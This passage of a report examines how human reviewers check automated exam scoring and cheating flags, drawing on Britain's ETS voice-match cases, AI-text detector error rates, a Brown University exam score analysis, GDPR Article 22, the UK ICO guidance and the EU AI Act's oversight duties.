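| March 2021 | Home Office | A 2017 court ruling in other students' cases | Agreed that he could appeal from within Britain |
| May 2021 | Home Office | His human rights claim and ETS's finding | Refused the claim |
| January 2025 | First-tier Tribunal, in a second hearing after an earlier decision was set aside | His testimony, an expert's report and earlier rulings | Found that he had probably cheated |
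| September 2025 | Upper Tribunal | Whether the judge had made a legal error | Dismissed his appeal |

Nobody in this sequence tested the voice match itself after ETS's own check. The Upper Tribunal acknowledged that the Home Office had no further evidence to give the student, because it held only the word "invalid" beside his details. To the tribunal's knowledge, ETS has never given reasons for an individual result. The student's lawyers sent ETS 13 questions in 2022 and got no answers. They sent 21 more in 2024, and ETS's solicitors replied that they could not help further because ETS was not a party to the case.

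The tribunal accepted that this left him in a difficult position, but reasoned that evidence nobody had could neither weaken the Home Office's case nor support his. Although that reasoning is sound for a single hearing, it means a company can make its finding harder to challenge by not explaining it.

The student's best argument was that he had no reason to pay a proxy, because he had passed a speaking test at another college two months earlier. He had to retake it only because it was paired with a writing test, which he had failed. The First-tier judge answered that the failure must have hurt his confidence and that his visa was about to run out. The judge also held it against him that he gave few details about the test day, which had been more than twelve years earlier. The Upper Tribunal said it might not have reached the same conclusions, but it could overturn them only for a legal error.

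In other cases, accused people argued that ETS had mixed up the files, or that a corrupt centre had secretly replaced their answers with a proxy's. The Upper Tribunal (2024) examined the theory of secret proxies and concluded that centres had generally worked with the candidates. It also considered a comparison with Britain's Post Office scandal, in which sub-postmasters had to show that the Horizon computer system was faulty, but it saw no evidence of similar faults at ETS. A digital forensics expert for the Home Office had thought a mix-up unlikely unless someone with advanced computer skills was involved. Still, an accused person can hardly find such a fault without the original files and their timestamps.

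The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026) relies on these rulings and tells caseworkers that a bare denial isn't enough. Accused people still win sometimes. In November 2024, a judge allowed one appeal on human rights grounds, and the Home Office challenged that decision in the Upper Tribunal. Under the 2026 instructions, if a judge finds that someone in Britain didn't cheat, they generally get six months' permission to stay, during which they must apply for another visa or leave. Someone who has already left gets a free visa application.

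### A percentage and an essay

Detectors of AI-written text give a reviewer even less to check than the ETS listeners had. A detector analyzes only the wording and gives the teacher a figure, such as a 92% likelihood that an essay is AI-generated. The teacher can reread the essay but can't tell from the wording who wrote it.

If a proctoring video shows a phone in someone's lap, the reviewer can work out which question the person was answering and ask for an explanation. An appeal panel can watch the same footage and disagree. When the evidence is a detector's percentage, the panel can only decide whether to trust the software. The percentage also isn't the probability that the student broke a rule, because that depends on how many students use AI and on what the rules allow. Eaton (2023) expects mixed human and machine writing to become normal. If a university lets students correct their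 grammar with a chatbot, even a perfectly accurate detector could flag permitted work.

AI detectors have performed better in tests since 2023, according to studies reviewed in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026). Weber-Wulff and others (2023) tested 14 detectors and found overall accuracy below 80%. The detectors missed about a fifth of AI-generated passages, and about half of those that had been edited or machine-paraphrased. Van Vlasselaer and others (2026) tested four detectors on 160 documents of known origin and found few false positives. One detector also did well on AI text disguised as human writing. Van Vlasselaer and others still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

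One reason for that caution is that only 40 of their 160 documents were entirely human-written. Even if a detector flagged none of the 40, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 700.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Liang and others (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Newer detectors may have closed this gap, but a test on 40 human-written documents is too small to show whether they have.

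Running the essay through a second detector adds less than it seems to, because both tools analyse the same words and may wrongly flag the same plain style. Evidence from outside the text is more useful. A student may have drafts, notes or a file history, and a teacher can ask them to explain their argument. Ellis and others (2022) describe how investigators of bought essays use academic judgement and check the bibliography. Both sides can check, for instance, whether a cited book exists.

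Teachers may also recognise a chatbot's style themselves, especially if they use one often. But a teacher who has already seen a 92% detector score may find signs of AI in ordinary prose, just as a proctor may become suspicious of a harmless glance after an alert. A university could give staff essays of known origin, without detector scores, to measure how often each person wrongly suspects a human writer. It needs this error rate before treating that person's impression as evidence.

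### What a collapse in exam scores can prove

Teachers also suspect AI use when marks are unusually high. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University in the US, gave his 86 students a closed-book, take-home midterm. They had eleven hours to complete it, though he had designed it to take two. The average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 on earlier midterms that he considered easier.

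Serrano had evidence besides the scores. Many students had proved one result with the same convoluted argument, although a short proof was standard. When he gave his questions to ChatGPT, it produced that argument too. Some study partners had also handed in almost identical papers with the same errors, which might mean they copied from each other, with or without AI.

Serrano then announced a proctored final and said he would cancel the midterm if the two sets of grades didn't roughly match. After that, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59, who had averaged 95.7 on the midterm, averaged 48.8 on the final. He cancelled the midterm and submitted the scores to the university's committee on the academic code. He considered the university's response inadequate and publicly claimed that at least 50 students had used AI.

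Other people suggested that the final was harder, that students were anxious, or that they had simply done better with more time. Topaz and Bahl tested these explanations on the anonymous scores of the 59 students. If both exams measure the same ability and everyone's score falls by a similar amount, the better students should still tend to come out ahead. In their basic model,

correlation between the two exams = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

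σ is the spread of ability between students, and τ is the chance variation in one student's score. With σ at 12 points and τ at 7, the correlation is 0.75. It falls to about 0.59 in the simulations because many students get the maximum score and others leave the course. In the real class, the correlation was 0.06.

The researchers then shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times to see what correlations chance would produce. In 95% of the shuffles, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.26, so the observed correlation of 0.06 was ordinary for unrelated scores. The test would have detected an underlying correlation of 0.5 in 93% of simulated classes, but one of 0.2 in only 23%. A strong link between the exams is therefore unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

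Students' score changes also varied more than the innocent explanations predict. One student gained 4 points and another lost 100. In the basic model, none of 2,000 simulated classes had both a correlation as low and changes as varied as the real class. Even when the researchers adjusted the simulations to reproduce both class averages, simulated classes matched the real one only if chance accounted for more than half of the variation in scores.

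So a harder final that lowered everyone's marks by a similar amount doesn't explain the scores well. Widespread AI use on the midterm would fit them, but so would a final that tested substantially different knowledge and skills. Serrano's comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence of AI use, though it applies only to papers that contained the unusual proof.

The scores are even weaker evidence about any one student. Students with perfect midterms scored anywhere from 0 to 86 on the final. The student who scored 86 could have used AI on the midterm and then studied hard, and one who scored 0 might have been ill or given up. If midterm and final scores are unrelated across the class, a low final score isn't evidence that a particular student cheated on the midterm.

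Knowing roughly how many people cheated does not help either. If Serrano's minimum is exactly right, 50 of the 86 students (58%) used AI, so a student picked at random probably did. A panel that asked only whether each student was more likely than not to have cheated could find against all 86 and be wrong about 36. The British tribunals apply the same standard, but in those cases ETS had at least claimed a match for each person's own test.

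### Access, appeals and the cases nobody sees

| | What reviewers could check | What the accused could use | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British voice matches | Listeners had the recordings, but the Home Office had only ETS's classification | At first no recordings, later short clips without timestamps | At first often only from abroad, later human rights appeals within Britain |
| AI-text detector | The essay and a percentage | Their drafts, notes and file history, if they kept them | Depends on the institution |
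| Brown exam | The exam papers, ChatGPT's answers and the class's scores | Their own paper and their ability to explain it | The university's academic code process |

Someone accused of using a chatbot after a detector flagged their essay may be better placed to respond than the test-takers accused in Britain were, because they can keep records of how they wrote it. The test-takers couldn't keep recordings of their speaking tests. One student told the National Audit Office that the Home Office had recorded his test as taking place in Leicester, when he had taken it in London. He had bank records that placed him in London that day, but officials replied that he could still have used a proxy.

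A new test can sometimes limit the harm without proving anyone guilty. Serrano's rule cancelled the midterm for the whole class, so it didn't depend on identifying the cheats, although honest students lost good marks. The Home Office likewise offered another test to 1,400 people with questionable results who were waiting for visa extensions, and about 350 accepted. People with invalid results had no such option. A retest couldn't have shown who spoke on the old recording, but it would have let honest students prove their English was good enough to study.

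Appeal results don't measure how often the original findings were wrong. By March 2019, people with invalid or questionable results, and a few whom ETS had cleared, had won 40% of the first-stage appeals that judges heard. Many won because of their family life in Britain. The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing only up to September 2016. In 17% of those 385 cases, the person had shown that they took the test honestly, and in another 57% the department hadn't proved cheating. If the 17% held for all 2,664 appeals that people with invalid results had won, about 450 people would have shown that they were honest. That is 1.3% of all invalid results, more than the Home Office's expert had estimated. However, the early cases may not be typical, and judges can mistakenly believe someone who cheated.

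These figures exclude people who never appealed. A campaign group told the audit office that some students had spent more than £40,000 on their cases, and those who had already gone home found it hard to instruct British lawyers. Some honest people probably gave up, as did some cheats who expected to lose. Cheats whose results were "released" had no reason to appeal.

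## What laws and professional standards require of the reviewer

When a British official cancelled a visa because ETS had classed a test as invalid, the official made the decision but had nothing to check. Whether this kind of involvement counts as human review is now a legal question. European privacy law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and a separate EU law, the AI Act, will regulate the design and use of scoring and proctoring software. Testing bodies also have their own professional standards.

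### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards. Article 22 doesn't specify what the human who intervenes must know or do.

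Because of the word "solely", a programme might hope to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the lender's decision and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

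The Court closed the gap by ruling that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

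The British voice matches left a similar gap because the Home Office couldn't explain ETS's findings and ETS was unwilling to. But even if the SCHUFA ruling had applied to those students, it might not have helped them. Two listeners had checked each match, so ETS could have argued that its findings weren't solely automated.

The ruling is more relevant to a university that rejects every applicant below a fixed score on a machine-scored English test. The university clearly draws strongly on the score, and an admissions officer who only applies the cut-off adds no judgement of their own. A court could still treat this case differently, because the ruling concerned a credit agency's prediction of whether someone would repay a loan.

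For cheating flags, it is less obvious what "strongly" should mean. A high rate of agreement, such as the 91% of genuine copy-typing flags that Duolingo's proctors upheld at first, doesn't settle it, because the detector may simply be accurate. It would be more informative to compare decisions on the same sessions with and without a flag:

influence of the flag = share judged to be cheating with the flag − share judged to be cheating without it

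Earlier proctors had passed every session in the planted-flag experiment, so the flag's influence was roughly 50 percentage points in the first round and 29 in the second. The Court's test doesn't require such a measurement, but a programme could use one to defend its claim that proctors really make the decisions.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it replaced Article 22 with new provisions on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation can usually make such decisions if it informs people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.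 Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists five criteria for "meaningful" human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while their assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and should consider the data and factors relevant to the decision. The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it, and wants a record of how the reviewer was involved.

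The guidance names awarding grades as something that may affect a person significantly. It also distinguishes between evaluating someone and applying a simple rule that a human has already set. Marking multiple-choice answers with a key looks like rule-following, while an engine that judges an essay is probably making an evaluation. If the scoring and proctoring designs described earlier were subject to British law, the draft test would probably apply as follows:

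| Design | Would the human involvement be meaningful? |
|---|---|
| A person scores every essay, and the engine only triggers a second human reading | Yes |
| The engine scores everything, and people read a random sample | Not for answers outside the sample |
| People score the answers on which the engine has low confidence | Only for those answers |
| A person rescores an answer if the test taker complains | No, because the original score has already taken effect |
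| A proctor reviews every flag before the programme acts on it | Yes, if the proctor has the recording and is free to dismiss the flag |
| An official acts on the word "invalid" | Probably not, because the official hasn't considered the data behind it |

The second row is the most awkward for testing programmes. In Texas in spring 2024, the engine gave 71% of essays a score or an automatic zero without a human reading them. The ICO says ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Checking a random sample also leaves the other scores without human involvement, though it may still be the best way to measure the engine's accuracy.

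The draft also asks the reviewer to consider the data on which the decision was based, but not to look for independent evidence. A proctor who carefully watches the clip behind a gaze flag could meet all five criteria and still be unable to tell whether the test-taker was thinking or reading notes. The criteria don't mention how much time a reviewer needs. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consultation on the draft ended on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), and the final wording may differ.

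Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, has a stricter rule for marking. Its 2024 statement on artificial intelligence said that using AI as the sole marker of students' work did not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement. This prevents an exam board from adopting the Texas design, in which the engine alone scores most essays. But the word "sole" leaves unclear whether an examiner can accept an engine's proposed mark after a few seconds. The work would nominally have two markers, though the examiner may have contributed very little.

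### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates software according to its intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes four in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Organisations may use high-risk systems, but the systems and their users must meet extra requirements.

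The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the high-risk list. A supplier can't take a system off the list simply by requiring a human reviewer. A scoring engine is high-risk if its scores count towards a final grade or qualification, even if it only proposes them to a teacher. A system that only gives feedback on practice exercises isn't high-risk. Proctoring software is covered whether it's used online or in an exam hall, and whether it analyses the session live or afterwards.

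The draft excludes software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism, because students write these without supervision. By the same reasoning, detectors of AI-written coursework would fall outside the category, and the Act's oversight duties would not cover them. Human review of these detectors' results is among the weakest, because a teacher with a percentage has less evidence to check than a proctor with a recording.

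Systems on the list can still be exempt if they do only a limited task, such as preparing files or improving the result of a completed human activity. In one of the draft's examples, a proctor notices a student looking away or typing strangely, then uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system labels the behaviour as consistent with cheating and highlights unusual keystrokes or mouse movements. The Commission would exempt this system because the proctor suspected cheating before using it.

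That example is questionable. The proctor hasn't completed the judgement, since the AI's report will help decide whether to investigate. If the report relies on the same typing that made the proctor suspicious, the proctor may also count the same evidence twice. And no system that profiles people can be exempt. Under the GDPR, profiling means using software to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's reliability or behaviour, which seems to describe this system. The Commission warns in the draft that education systems will often profile people, so it may need to change the example or explain why this isn't profiling.

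### What oversight must make possible

Article 14 of the Act contains the main rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it isn't working properly
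- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when such a system is used to make or assist decisions about them, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The logs could help someone challenge a cheating flag soon after a test, but they may be deleted before a longer dispute ends. One student spent eleven years disputing ETS's finding.

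These duties cover authority and training, two of the conditions for effective review, fairly well. They do less to ensure that reviewers resist automation bias, because a person can be aware of the bias and still show it. Greek teachers were sceptical of AI grading but still left much of a wrong AI score in place. A supplier could probably meet the awareness requirement with a training module and an on-screen warning, although neither proves that anyone will catch an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the same duties and discusses how to test whether organisations meet them. A checklist is easy to complete, but it can only confirm that the training and the override button exist. To find out whether they work, someone has to observe reviewers dealing with known errors.

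Article 14 also has a stricter rule that applies only to remote biometric identification, in which software tries to work out who someone is by comparing their face or voice with many others in a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't cover ordinary exam flags, such as those for gaze or copy-typing, because they don't identify people in this way. Annex III also excludes systems whose only purpose is to check that a person is who they claim to be, such as one that compares a test taker's face with their identity document.

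ETS's search for repeated voices came closer to this kind of identification, but it is unclear whether it would meet the legal definition. Even if it did, the two-person rule would have changed little, because ETS already had two listeners check each match separately.

None of these duties applies to exam systems yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under that law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private testing company could therefore keep using an older engine outside the rules for years, but a state exam authority could do so only until the 2030 deadline. The amendment also clarifies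 that an organisation's general duty to support its staff's knowledge of AI doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level.

### What testing bodies ask for

The main professional reference in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish together. Under the standards, programmes should document the accuracy of computer scoring, monitor the quality of all scoring, and correct systematic errors. A programme that may cancel a score for suspected cheating should explain the type of evidence and the procedure to the test taker, not just tell them that their result is "invalid". It should also give them a chance to respond and let them see the evidence on request.

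Burstein and colleagues point out that the 2014 standards cover automated scoring but not newer issues, such as what test developers need to know about AI. They distinguish standards, which set out specific practices, from guidelines, which make broader recommendations. More recent documents from the Association of Test Publishers, an industry body, and the US education department describe human involvement as crucial oversight at critical decision points, but this description doesn't address how often the human reviewer is right.

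Duolingo has published its own standards for responsible AI, which cover validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. One goal is to have human experts help evaluate the scoring engine's accuracy and fairness. Experts write the scoring criteria, and people label the answers that developers use to build and test the engine. For security, people review the software's plagiarism flags. The company compared its standards with a US government framework for managing AI risks and consulted an outside specialist, but this mainly shows that the principles are conventional. Evaluating the engine doesn't measure the reviewers' performance. Duolingo tested that separately by planting false flags.

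| Rules | What they require of human review | Do they require evidence that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request, where a contract or consent permits an automated decision | No |
| ICO's draft guidance | A trained person with authority considers every decision | No, only a record of their involvement |
| Ofqual's 2024 position | AI must not be the sole marker | Not as part of this rule |
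| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people can understand and override the system | Not explicitly, though oversight must be "effective" |
| 2014 testing standards | Programmes monitor scoring and correct systematic errors | Partly, for scores |
| Duolingo's standards | Human experts help evaluate the engine, and people review flags | For the engine, not explicitly for reviewers |

The 2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing come closest to requiring checks on reviewers' accuracy, because a programme can't show that its scoring is accurate without checking how its raters perform. For cheating flags, they protect the accused person's chance to reply but don't require programmes to measure how many false flags proctors uphold.

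### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. He cites experiments in which people struggled to judge when an algorithm was wrong, and argues that a policy protects no one if reviewers can't do what it expects of them. In his view, such a policy also makes a faulty tool look acceptable, because officials can answer every objection by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

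A proctoring company can train its proctors, warn them about automation bias and give them a button to dismiss flags. If a proctor then upholds a false flag, the company can blame that employee, even if the recording contained nothing that could have settled the matter. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the person followed the oversight instructions will matter. It is reasonable to ask whether a careless reviewer followed instructions, but this focuses attention on the person with the least influence over the software, the workload and the evidence on the screen.

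Supporters of oversight can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns people working with whatever display and instructions they happened to get, and that both can be changed. Duolingo's proctors upheld far fewer planted flags after the company rewrote its instructions, and an organisation can influence most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Removing the reviewer would also let more false accusations through, since even before the revision those proctors stopped half of the ones that the planted flags would have produced.

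The reply is sound, but it defends only oversight that has been designed and tested. Untested oversight would satisfy most of the rules in the table, which is Green's complaint. He doesn't propose abolishing human review, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get democratic approval before it starts using one. A state education department could do all three before it buys a scoring engine. Public approval makes less sense for a private English test, but the company could still be required to test its reviewers with planted errors and publish the results.

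The European Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. In them, it could interpret "effectively overseen" to mean that a supplier or testing programme must show how many known errors its reviewers catch.
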